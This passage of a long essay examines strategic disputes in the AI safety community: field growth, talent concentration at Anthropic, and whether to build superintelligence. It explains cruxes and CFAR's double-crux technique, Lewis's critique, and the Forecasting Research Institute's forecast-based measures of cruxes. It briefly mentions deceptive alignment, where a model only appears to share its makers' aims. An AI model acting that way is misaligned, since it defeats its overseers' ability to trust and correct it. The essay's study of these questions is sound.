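# Identifying cruxes in strategic disagreements within the AI safety community

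## The community, its three disputes and what a crux is

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners, policy specialists and company employees who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and who work to make one less likely. They disagree over how fast the community should grow, whether too many of its able people work for one company, and whether the world should build superintelligent machines carefully or refuse to build them. A belief is a crux for someone in one of these disputes if changing their mind about it would also change their conclusion. People look for cruxes to find out which beliefs a long argument depends on, which the people arguing often cannot say themselves.

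### Who the community is

People disagree about where the field of AI safety begins and ends. On the simplest account, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this account in tension with how many safety researchers and organisations think and talk. Research on the present-day harms of AI is mostly called AI ethics, and observers often set the ethics and safety groups against each other, as Ahmed and colleagues note in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. The three disputes are among the narrower group of safety researchers, who came to AI through a concern with existential risk, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

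*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the AI safety community to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000 and wrote about machines that might improve themselves without limit. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Many of them gather on LessWrong, a forum of the "rationalist" movement, whose members try to reason more accurately. A few established academics, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, took up the subject, but until quite recently most of their colleagues thought it fringe.

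Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a given effort does the most good, brought money and more people. It began largely with malaria nets and deworming before many of its members turned to AI. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these overlapping circles have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They say its members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

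Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. It was called Open Philanthropy until it announced its new name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has funded AI safety since 2015. By Transformer's count, it has granted more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". Transformer discloses that Coefficient is also its own main funder. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, is another grantee, and it is hard to find a description of the field by anyone close to it whom Coefficient does not fund.

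Several research organisations come up often in the disputes. METR evaluates what the most capable AI models can do. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded. Redwood Research, led by Buck Shlegeris, does technical safety research outside the AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research because he thought that deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its makers' aims, was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it. GovAI works on policy and runs fellowships. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models.

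Other organisations exist mainly to supply these with people. MATS, which Stanford students started as a part-time project, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. BlueDot Impact teaches courses on AI safety. Kairos runs a remote mentorship programme called SPAR and supports university groups. Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley that houses several safety organisations and runs fellowships. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches techniques for clearer thinking. Campaign groups such as PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI want governments or the public to stop the most dangerous AI development.

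The frontier AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), train the most capable models. All three also employ safety researchers, and people move easily between them and the nonprofits. Neel Nanda's career has involved several of these groups. He told Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient, for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), that he found LessWrong at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, got involved with the effective altruism group at Cambridge, took advice from 80,000 Hours, did three internships in AI safety, and accepted a job at Anthropic. He is now at Google DeepMind.

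The AI safety community is close-knit. Transformer's reporter thought it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier company. So a researcher who says that nobody should take a certain job quite likely has a friend who holds it.

### The three disputes

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews held that year with 17 experts, using a standard list of questions. The interviewer asked them to imagine that the community had prevented a catastrophe and to say what it had done. Their field is more divided on strategy than an outsider might infer.

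Capacity-building, also called field-building, is work that brings people into AI safety or trains them. Bergal, who works on it at Coefficient, concludes that the community should do much more of it, and that many people now taking research and policy jobs should do it instead. Others conclude that the community should grow more slowly or not at all. One commenter under her post suggests that capacity-building has so far done more harm than good, counting its effects broadly. Another expects some kinds of it to be extremely good for the world and others extremely bad, in which case it would be a mistake to ask whether the community should do more or less of it overall.

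Talent concentration is the gathering of a large share of safety-minded people at one employer, in this case Anthropic. Some people conclude that anyone who wants AI to go well should work there if they can, and that it is harmless or beneficial if many others do the same. Their opponents would rather see this talent spread across nonprofits, governments, universities and other companies. A related view applies to AI companies in general. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026), for instance, treats it as a loss when someone finishes a training programme and picks an AI company over a research organisation.

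The remaining dispute is about superintelligence, roughly an AI system far more capable than any human. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark divides the community into two camps. Camp A wants its own company or country to build superintelligence first, and to build it safely. Camp B opposes racing to build it. People from both camps signed a short statement about the risk of extinction in 2023. In 2025, Tegmark offered the heads of all the American frontier AI companies a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and none of them signed. Tegmark belongs to Camp B, and some of the people he was describing did not think his description of Camp A fit them.

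### What a crux is

LessWrong illustrates a crux with two people, call them Ana and Ben, who disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake. Ana believes there are no crocodiles in the water, and Ben believes there are. Each would change their mind about swimming if they changed their mind about the crocodiles, so the presence of crocodiles is a crux for both of them. They can look for crocodiles instead of arguing about whether the lake is safe.

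Most of the reasons people give for a conclusion are not cruxes. Suppose that Ben also dislikes cold water. This counts against swimming, and he may well mention it, but he would refuse to swim even in a heated lake because of the crocodiles. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien describes how someone who is arguing to win may bury the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points and let the opponent waste time refuting the others. This need not be deliberate.

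Now suppose Ben believes both that the lake has crocodiles and that a factory upstream has poisoned it. Crocodiles are still a crux for Ana, who would get out at once if she saw one. They are no longer a crux for Ben, because the poison would keep him on the bank even if he learned that there were no crocodiles. The poison alone is not a crux for him either, since the crocodiles would keep him out of clean water. He would change his mind if he learned that the lake had neither. Ana could therefore prove that there are no crocodiles, and Ben would still stay out. He would not be arguing in bad faith, since she would have addressed her crux rather than his.

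A double crux is a belief that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Double crux is also the name of the conversation technique that CFAR developed for finding one.

Sabien's wording is a little looser than LessWrong's. He describes a crux as an underlying belief with the potential to change the conclusion, but almost any supporting reason has some potential to do that, including Ben's cold water. The stricter meaning, that the conclusion would change if the belief did, is more useful because it rules out some supporting reasons. It also fits one of Sabien's examples, in which someone favours dress codes in schools because they believe the codes reduce distraction and soften class differences. If they learn that neither effect occurs, they may drop the conclusion, or they may discover that they had other reasons all along, in which case the stated beliefs were never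 the crux.

Beliefs also come in degrees, which the lake story leaves out. If Ben thinks there's a 60% chance of crocodiles and Ana persuades him to lower it to 20%, his belief about the crux has changed a lot, but he still, sensibly, won't swim. For most questions about AI, nobody can check the answer directly, so it matters how far a belief would have to shift before the person acted differently.

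### Four sources of disagreement

Two people can reach opposite conclusions because they use words differently, hold different beliefs about facts or the future, value different things, or disagree about what a particular person or organisation is well placed to do. Identifying the cause is useful because evidence helps with some of these differences but hardly at all with others.

People can agree on a phrase while meaning different things by it. Sabien retells the story of Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst in the 1950s whose team had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, though some of them meant a 20% chance and others 80%. "Don't build superintelligence" is similarly ambiguous. To some of the people commenting on Tegmark's post it means never, and to others it means not until someone can do it safely. Several commenters replied that both groups want the same moratorium now,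 so the difference, though real, is not yet a crux for anything either would do. A commenter from OpenAI raised a more basic objection to the 2025 statement, that "superintelligence" has no agreed definition.

The growth dispute depends partly on where the people brought in by the training programmes end up working. If a large share of them went on to make AI more powerful, that would count heavily against the programmes. Career records could in principle show whether this happened, but the records are poor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of everything its author could find on the subject in late April 2026, reports many gaps and says the only sources available are often outdated or unreliable. Forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can look up the answer. One commenter under Tegmark's post proposed redrawing the camps around two forecasts, with one camp thinking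 it nearly impossible to stop the race and the other thinking it nearly impossible to build superintelligence safely while the race continues.

Some disagreements would remain even with perfect information. If everyone knew superintelligence would not kill us, one participant in the same discussion would still want humanity at large to have a say in whether anyone builds it, and would not build it if people said it went against their values. Another supports democratic input but will not make popular consent a condition, and points to seat belts and the smallpox vaccine as good things the public once opposed. Part of this disagreement is factual, about how often the public is wrong, but settling that part would not determine how much consent is worth for its own sake.

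The last source is easy to miss because people tend to state their advice as if it applied to everyone. Bergal believes that many recent hires at the larger safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation and would have more impact that way. Shlegeris replied that anyone who could do this should strongly consider it, but that he did not know how many of the hires could. Their exchange is mostly about what these particular people are good at, not the value of capacity-building, and the right answer may differ from person to person. *Now what?*, a post for newcomers to field-building, similarly suggests that a reader's comparative advantage may lie in helping others rather than in research.

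One commenter on Tegmark's post holds that people should try hard for global coordination, should also invest in safety in case the rush continues, and should not want a relatively responsible developer to stop on its own. These views are consistent, because the first is about what the world should attempt and the last is about what one company should do while the others carry on. The position does not fit neatly into either of Tegmark's camps, and the commenter was annoyed that he did not seem to understand it.

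## Finding a crux in conversation

Most people who disagree can't immediately say what their cruxes are when the other person asks. Double crux is a technique meant to help them find out. CFAR was teaching it by October 2015, and around the end of 2016 its curriculum director, Sabien, published a long explanation for people who had not been to a workshop. He described the core idea as fairly settled and the execution as still changing.

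In double crux, each person looks for what would change their own mind and tells the other. In an ordinary argument, each person guesses what the other's view depends on and attacks that, even though each knows best what would change their own mind.

### The procedure

The version in CFAR's handbook has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, where one person thinks something 60% likely and the other 90%.
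2. Make it concrete. Define the terms and choose a specific case, preferably a choice between actions. "How much of our next $10,000 should go to research?" is easier to answer than "Is research more important than advertising?"
3. Look for a double crux. Each person lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists.
4. Check it with the crux test. Each person imagines learning that they were wrong about the suspected crux, and asks whether they would really change their conclusion.
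5. Repeat, with the shared crux as the new disagreement, until you reach something that you can look up or test.

CFAR counts finding a shared crux as a victory, even though it doesn't settle the original question. Suppose one person believes both the disputed conclusion A and the crux B, and the other believes neither. The believer has agreed to give up A if B turns out to be false, and the doubter has agreed to accept A if B turns out to be true. Together they hold that A is true if and only if B is. They still disagree, but they now agree about which evidence would decide the matter, and they can look for it together.

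One reader objected that this makes A and B equivalent, and that a claim can't explain its own equivalent. But A and B are equivalent only given everything else these two people take for granted. "There are crocodiles in the lake" doesn't mean the same as "it is unsafe to swim", and it is much easier to check.

### Ruling out a verbal dispute

Before any of this, the two people should check that they aren't just using a word differently. Sabien counts it as a success if the disagreement disappears once they have clarified their terms. "Verbal Disputes" (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives a more exact method. Roughly, a dispute is verbal if it arises entirely from a disagreement about what some word means. To test for this, the two people stop using the word and look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, they have a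 real disagreement and a clearer statement of it. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

William James's story of the squirrel is the standard illustration of a verbal dispute. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people argue about whether he has gone round the squirrel. Once they stop using the words "gone round", they agree about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, and there is nothing left to argue about. Chalmers allows that some words may be so basic that nobody can restate the dispute without them, and "should" is a plausible candidate. Two people who can't restate their disagreement about what the community should do without using "should" may still disagree.

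Two people who disagree about growth in the AI safety community can try restating their positions without the word "growth." One may have used it to mean more people in paid safety jobs, and the other to mean more people at meetups and on LessWrong. They may find that they both want more of the first and care little about the second. Or they may find that they still disagree, for example about whether a funder should pay to train fifty more newcomers next year.

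The term "safety researcher" is a harder case. Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company trains its chatbot to follow instructions reliably. One person calls her a safety researcher and another says she is improving the product. Without the label, they would probably describe her working day the same way. If they also agree about how much her work reduces the risk of a catastrophe and how much it speeds up the company, they disagree only about the label. If they disagree about either, they have a disagreement that was obscured by the label and bears directly on whether it is good to train more people like her.

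### A conversation about growth

Carla thinks the AI safety community should grow faster, and Dev thinks it shouldn't. (I have invented both of them, and all their numbers.)

Carla and Dev begin by banning the word "grow". They discover that Dev has been picturing crowded parties in Berkeley, and Carla more people with safety jobs. Dev doesn't object to what Carla has in mind, so part of the dispute disappears, but he still doubts that training programmes lead to more people with safety jobs.

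Next they choose a case. A funder has $1 million, which would pay for either a fellowship for fifty newcomers or a year's work by four experienced researchers. Carla would fund the fellowship, and Dev would fund the researchers.

Carla and Dev each write a list alone. Carla writes that there are enough good mentors for fifty fellows, and that many of the fellows would not otherwise get into safety work. Dev writes that good mentors are already overstretched, and that a crowd of beginners lowers the standard of discussion. Both lists include the supply of mentors, and Carla and Dev disagree about it, so it looks like a double crux.

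To test it, Dev asks Carla what she would do if she learned that there were no mentors to spare. She says she would pay the researchers, because fellows with nobody to teach them would learn very little. Carla then asks Dev what he would do if twenty excellent mentors volunteered tomorrow. He starts to say that he would run the fellowship, then realises that he wouldn't. He says anyone good enough to win a place would have found a way into the field without it.

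So the mentor shortage is a crux for Carla but not for Dev. Without the test, Carla might have spent a week collecting evidence about mentors, and Dev would have conceded the point without changing his overall position.

His answer suggests a better candidate. How many of the fifty fellows would be working on safety two years later only because of the fellowship? Carla guesses fifteen and Dev guesses two. Carla says that if it were two, she would pay the researchers. Dev says that if it were ten or more, he would run the fellowship. But when he tries to imagine that it really is ten, he hesitates, because he wouldn't give up four experienced researchers for ten people writing newsletters. They change the claim to "at least ten people with full-time jobs in safety research or policy", and now neither of them hesitates, so they have a double crux. It also accounts for the mentors, because a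 fellowship without any would be unlikely to produce ten such people.

They then look for the source of this disagreement. Both expect 70% of the fellows, or 35 people, to have safety jobs after two years. Carla thinks 40% would have had such jobs without the fellowship, so it adds 15 people. Dev thinks 66% would have, so it adds only two. Nobody can observe what the fellows would have done without the fellowship, but the applicants who narrowly missed a place are a reasonable comparison group. If the share of fellows who get safety jobs is at least 20 percentage points higher than the share of these applicants who do, the fellowship adds ten or more people.

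A funder that ran the fellowship two years ago could find this out by emailing the people it rejected. The comparison is imperfect because some of them will have joined another programme, so Carla and Dev should agree in advance how to count them. They should also agree that a figure such as six would leave them both unsure.

Carla and Dev both wanted to do this. CFAR also describes a weaker form of double crux, for when only one person knows the technique. An angry opponent is likely to take a question about their "underlying reasons" as a trap. Sabien advises going first, by saying what would change your own mind and admitting where you are unsure.

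### Lewis's objections

In the best-known criticism, *Contra double crux*, Lewis (2017) argues that real disagreements rarely look like Carla and Dev's. His own views on whether God exists, or whether the top rate of British income tax should go up, depend on many considerations that point in different directions, so refuting one would usually change his view little. If it is unusual for a person's view to depend on a single crux, it must be rarer still for two people to share the same one.

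Cruxes can also be one-sided. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman, another researcher, about whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, while Shulman might reasonably still think well of MIRI for other reasons if he lost.

He also thinks the concept is confused, and that people who say "crux" usually mean "strong consideration", a term we already have. He argues that if B is strictly a crux for A, so that you would give up A on learning that B is false, you can't consistently be more confident of A than of B. Suppose someone is 90% sure that raising taxes is bad, and says their crux is that it would cause a recession, which they think is 60% likely. If they would drop their view in the 40% of cases without a recession, they can be at most 60% sure of it. To be 90% sure, they would have to think that raising taxes is at least 75% likely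 to be bad even without a recession (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9), which would make the recession only a strong consideration.

This is a little harsh, since someone might count as changing their mind when their confidence falls below 50%, rather than to zero. But with the recession at 60%, they could be at most 80% sure even by that standard. Lewis offered to bet, at five to one in the other side's favour, that people trained in the technique would break his rule with more than a quarter of their supposed cruxes. I don't know of anyone who has run the test.

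His last worry is that double crux could make people's beliefs worse. If careful thinkers usually rest a view on many considerations, someone who finds that their own view depends on only one should be alarmed and check whether experts agree that it matters so much. Two people who are pleased to find a double crux may instead settle it and end up agreeing, but both be wrong because they gave that one consideration too much weight.

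CFAR's instructors accepted some of this. Eli Tyre, a contractor developing the technique for them, agreed that people often fail to find a double crux. He said they don't need to, because finding one person's crux already helps. He thought most of the value came from having the word "crux" and from habits people can use in any conversation, such as asking what would change their own mind.

But Tyre thought cruxes were more common than Lewis did. A view can have many reasons behind it and still depend on one assumption that nobody has mentioned. Tyre had many separate reasons to believe that gravity accelerates a falling object at about 9.8 metres per second squared, but all of them would become irrelevant if he learned that he was on the Moon. In his more realistic example, someone accepts every argument about the damage from climate change but still doesn't care about cutting emissions,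 because they think things are already so bad that only geoengineering will help. More evidence about the damage wouldn't change their mind.

Sabien replied that most people, most of the time, believe something mainly for one reason and collect the others afterwards, rather than carefully weighing many pieces of evidence. Another instructor wrote that a typical belief has many cruxes, and Lewis took this difference as a sign that CFAR didn't know what people were finding when they used its technique. The difference matters in practice because people can stop looking after finding one crux only if a belief usually has just one.

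Disputes in the AI safety community fall somewhere between these descriptions. Tyre thought double crux worked best for two people with similar goals who are deciding what to do, and people who all want to avoid an AI catastrophe fit that description fairly well. But many of them have spent years collecting arguments, which makes them more like Lewis on the existence of God.

### Many small reasons, and several necessary ones

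CFAR's explanation mentions people who have eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough. If Dev were like this, Carla could refute three of his reasons and he would still have enough. Refuting a fourth would change his mind, but only because she had already refuted the other three, so none of the eight is a crux. Sabien advises saying so openly and carrying on in whatever way seems best.

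Another defender of the technique suggested that Dev could pick the reason that would move him most. Lewis thought this was sensible but no longer double crux. He had seen good philosophers do something similar. Each person states the considerations that matter most to their view. They rank these by how much each one affects their confidence and how likely they are to change their minds about it, discuss them in that order, and move on when they stop making progress. Nobody has to find a single belief that would decide the whole question. I think Lewis's procedure is better than double crux for views that rest on many small reasons.

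It sometimes helps to combine the small reasons into one larger claim, as Carla and Dev did with the number of people their fellowship would add. But a claim that is too broad, such as "the fellowship is the better use of the money," would pass the crux test for both of them while only restating what they were arguing about.

A view can also depend on several things being true at once. Suppose Carla and Dev agree that the fellowship is worth funding only if there are enough mentors, the fellows wouldn't have entered the field anyway, and they will stay in it. Carla believes all three, and each is a crux for her, because she would change her mind if any one of them were false. Dev believes that the fellows will stay but doubts the other two conditions. Neither of these is a crux for him, because resolving one doubt would still leave the other, as with the crocodiles and the poison for Ben.

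Carla and Dev agree completely about what would make the fellowship worthwhile, but none of the three conditions is a double crux on its own. Their double crux is that there are enough mentors *and* the fellows wouldn't have come anyway, so they would have to investigate both. Someone who favours a plan that needs several things to go right will tend to have several cruxes, while an opponent who doubts two or more of those things may have no single crux, even if both people are reasoning well. This explains much of the one-sidedness that Lewis noticed.

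### Does a double crux have to exist?

Some people who use the technique argue that a double crux must exist, at least in principle, because of a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It applies to two people who start with the same prior probabilities and update them correctly on whatever evidence each receives. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end, then the two figures must be equal.

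The proof starts with the set of situations that Carla and Dev commonly know they might be in. Carla's probability must be the same, say 70%, whatever evidence she might have received within that set, because otherwise Dev couldn't be certain of it. So the probability of the event across the whole set is also 70%. The same reasoning applies to Dev's figure. Because they started with the same priors, the event has only one probability across the set, so their figures must match.

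Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't give us double cruxes, because it assumes that people start with the same priors and update perfectly, and real people don't. Lewis suspects that reasonable people often agree quite closely about the evidence they share and differ because of their priors, which come from a mixture of experience and intuition.

Even where the assumptions of Aumann's agreement theorem hold, the two people end up with the same probability but not necessarily the same reason for it. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such people can reach agreement by announcing their probabilities back and forth, without mentioning their evidence. Each of them could be relying on a hundred small clues. The theorem is also about how likely something is, whereas the disputes over growth, talent and superintelligence are about what to do, which depends partly on what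 people value.

CFAR instructors told one user that they had always found a double crux when they looked for one, although it sometimes took more than five hours. This is much better evidence than the theorem, but it only covers CFAR instructors.

### Whether it works

I have found no published controlled trial of double crux. The closest thing is an informal comparison at one CFAR workshop. Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the group, while Sabien talked with the other half about how conversations about disagreements go wrong and what a good one needs. The half that learned double crux did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But Sabien pointed out that only that half had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, which might account for the whole difference.

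CFAR also collected ratings from 124 people who had just tried the technique for about twenty minutes, and 49% said they had found a double crux. Those who found one rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.56 for those who didn't. The gap was about twice as large between people who had easily found something interesting to disagree about (8.14) and those who hadn't (7.08), so having a good disagreement to talk about may have mattered more than finding its crux.

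Beyond these figures, CFAR relied mostly on experience. Sabien said that CFAR had taught the technique to several hundred people at workshops, and to well over a thousand counting short courses, and that many more people had found it useful than had struggled with it. Lewis was unimpressed, because the people judging the technique had invented it and earned money by teaching it, and their students had often paid a lot to attend and had enjoyed the company. He argued that practitioners of alternative medicine can produce huge amounts of similar testimony. He wasn't accusing anyone of lying, but he thought it odd that an organisation that taught people about cognitive biases should trust its own impressions so much.

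In 2017, *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* noted that double crux had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR and that people mostly learned it by word of mouth. That could mean it is hard to learn from a written description, as Sabien believed, or that it isn't useful enough for people to bother learning it.

There are few public records of people in AI safety trying double crux on their own disputes. The clearest is *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* (Ngo, 2018), which describes a public double crux in Berkeley between Richard Ngo and Ben Pace about how valuable it was for people to go into AI policy and strategy. Ngo was optimistic and Pace was pessimistic, and they did not come close to finding a double crux during the event.

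After much more discussion, they arrived at some general cruxes about how people change the world. Pace thinks that small groups can have far more extreme effects than they could before the industrial revolution. He concludes that people should put serious effort into strategies that will probably fail but might succeed enormously, and he thinks AI policy is a bad place to find these. Ngo disagrees to some extent with all of this. He argues that MySpace would have become the leading social network if Facebook hadn't, so great success needn't mean great impact. He adds that many of the biggest wins of the past half-century, such as the eradication of smallpox, relied on governments.

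They also found a disagreement closer to AI. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical solution to alignment, but that there was perhaps a 50-50 chance of it getting the careful oversight it would need. Pace thought they probably wouldn't find a solution, but that if they did, people would probably implement it well. This looks to me like the best candidate for a double crux, because someone who worries mainly about how a solution will be used has good reason to want competent people in government, while someone who doubts there will be one has good reason to want them doing research.

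But Ngo says only that the difference affects their views, and there is no record of either man applying the crux test to it. He doesn't report that anyone changed their mind. Pace had hoped to write a reply but hadn't found the time when LessWrong's moderators chose to feature the post. The two also found they disagreed about growth. Ngo favoured a broader, more diverse community and Pace a narrower, more committed one, and they put off discussing it.

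In September 2021 Ngo had a longer argument with Yudkowsky about how hard alignment would be. They talked on the chat platform Discord, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating, and MIRI published the transcripts that November. Yudkowsky argued that an AI system able to do something drastic enough to protect the world from other AI systems would almost certainly be dangerous itself, because the same kind of reasoning would make it both effective and dangerous. Ngo thought it more plausible that a system could do very useful work, such as scientific research, before it became dangerous.

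Yudkowsky and Ngo found a belief that mattered a great deal to both of them, but they had trouble making it concrete. Yudkowsky based his view on a general theory of how effective planning works. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance, and much of the later discussion was about whether that was a fair question. Neither reversed his position. They got as far as the fifth step, but couldn't agree on an underlying claim that they could check.

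## Measuring a crux with conditional forecasts

A conversation like Carla and Dev's shows only whether a belief passes the crux test, but some cruxes change one person's view a lot and another's hardly at all. If people state their beliefs as probabilities, they can calculate how much a suspected crux matters to each of them and how much of their disagreement would remain if they learned the answer.

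### Splitting a forecast in two

Call the disputed claim U and the suspected crux C. Anyone's belief in U can be split into two cases:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

P(U) is how likely the person thinks U is today. P(C) is how likely they think C is, and P(not C) is 1 − P(C). P(U|C), read as "the probability of U given C", is how likely they would think U was if they learned that C was true, and P(U|not C) is how likely they would think U was if they learned that C was false. These last two are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume something else does or doesn't happen. In the formula, the person's belief in U today is an average of the two beliefs they might hold after learning whether C is true, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is.

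Suppose Ana and Ben are arguing about growing the AI safety field (the numbers in this example are invented). U is the claim that doubling the field in two years lowers catastrophic risk, and C is the claim that most newcomers end up at frontier AI companies.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that C is true | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Chance of U if C is true | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Chance of U if C is false | 0.95 | 0.70 |
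| Chance of U today | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Ana's last figure is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.80, and Ben's is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.30.

They start 0.50 apart. If they learn that most newcomers join frontier companies, Ana falls to 0.45 and Ben to 0.20. If they learn that most don't, Ana rises to 0.95 and Ben to 0.70. Either way they end up 0.25 apart, so settling C removes half of their disagreement. The other half must come from something else, perhaps a belief of Ben's that beginners take up too much of the experienced researchers' time, wherever they work later.

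C is still a double crux for them, if believing a claim means thinking it more likely than not. Each would change sides if they changed their mind about C, and learning whether C is true would put them on the same side. So resolving a double crux can get two people to agree on which side to take while leaving half of the gap between them.

### Value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses two measures of how good a crux is. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) sets out both. The first, value of information, is how far a person expects the answer to C to move their belief about U.

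One way to calculate how far someone expects to move is to average the sizes of the two possible moves, weighted by their probabilities. Ana has a 0.7 chance of moving up by 0.15 and a 0.3 chance of moving down by 0.35, so she expects to move by 0.21. Ben expects to move by 0.16. FRI uses logarithms instead, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doubles the risk, counts for more.

Its measure comes from a way of marking forecasts called the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that you gave to whatever actually happened. Value of information is the improvement in your log score on U that you expect from learning the answer to C:

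Value of information = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a yes-or-no question it is:

D[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. With base-10 logarithms, which reproduce FRI's published examples, the value of information is 0.067 for Ana and 0.038 for Ben.

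These figures are hard to interpret alone, so FRI expresses each as a percentage of the value of learning the answer to U itself, which is the maximum possible. Learning whether C is true gives Ana 31% of that maximum and Ben 14%. It makes sense that C matters more to Ana, because Ben already thinks C is probably true and would usually learn what he expected.

A question has a high value of information for someone only if they think the answer could go either way and would matter. FRI calls an event a "red flag" if it would greatly increase someone's estimate of the risk, however unlikely they think it is. Many people call these events cruxes too, but someone who gives an event a one-in-a-thousand chance will probably learn almost nothing from finding out whether it happens.

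### Value of discrimination

The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much the answer to C is expected to narrow the gap between two people. It needs a measure of the gap. If a and b are their probabilities for U, FRI adds the divergence in both directions:

G[a, b] = D[a, b] + D[b, a]

Value of discrimination is the gap today minus the gap they can expect once they know the answer:

Value of discrimination = G today − (w × G if C is true + (1 − w) × G if C is false)

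The weight w is a compromise between their probabilities for C. FRI turns each person's probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the square root. Ana's odds on C are 3 to 7, or 0.43, and Ben's are 4 to 1, or 4. The square root of their product is 1.31, which is a probability of 0.57.

For Ana and Ben, G starts at 0.485 and falls to an expected 0.172, so settling C removes about 65% of their disagreement on this scale, compared with 50% on the ordinary scale. Both figures are correct. The first is larger because G is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds, and settling C shrinks both gaps. A claim that a crux "explains 65% of the disagreement" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the scale.

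A crux is convergent if its value of discrimination is positive, which means two people can expect learning the answer to bring them closer together. It is divergent if the value is negative, which means they can expect to end up further apart. This happens when the likelier answer changes only one person's view and moves it away from the other's.

### The adversarial collaboration

FRI first tried these measures on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In 2022 it had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar reports that 169 forecasters worked through four stages of discussion between June and October. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both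 groups had good reasons to share persuasive arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

Some critics thought that the forecasters had spent too little time on AI, or hadn't met anyone who could argue well for worrying about it. So in April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, with 22 participants. It chose eleven "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained themselves well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Coefficient Giving, which funded the study under its old name, recommended many of the concerned group. Because participants were picked for disagreeing, the study's averages don't represent any larger population.

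Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why this might be the most important century, and questioned AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of these into questions that participants spent about ten minutes each on, and had them spend about an hour on each of four questions.

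The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI takes control but leaves most people alive would not count.

The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the study began.

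Misunderstanding between the two groups probably doesn't explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written for itself. This is close to an Ideological Turing Test, in which a person tries to state an opposing view well enough that its holders accept it as their own. But FRI's researchers made the comparison themselves. They did not ask participants whether the other group had understood them, though some participants said unprompted that it hadn't.

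### The strongest cruxes

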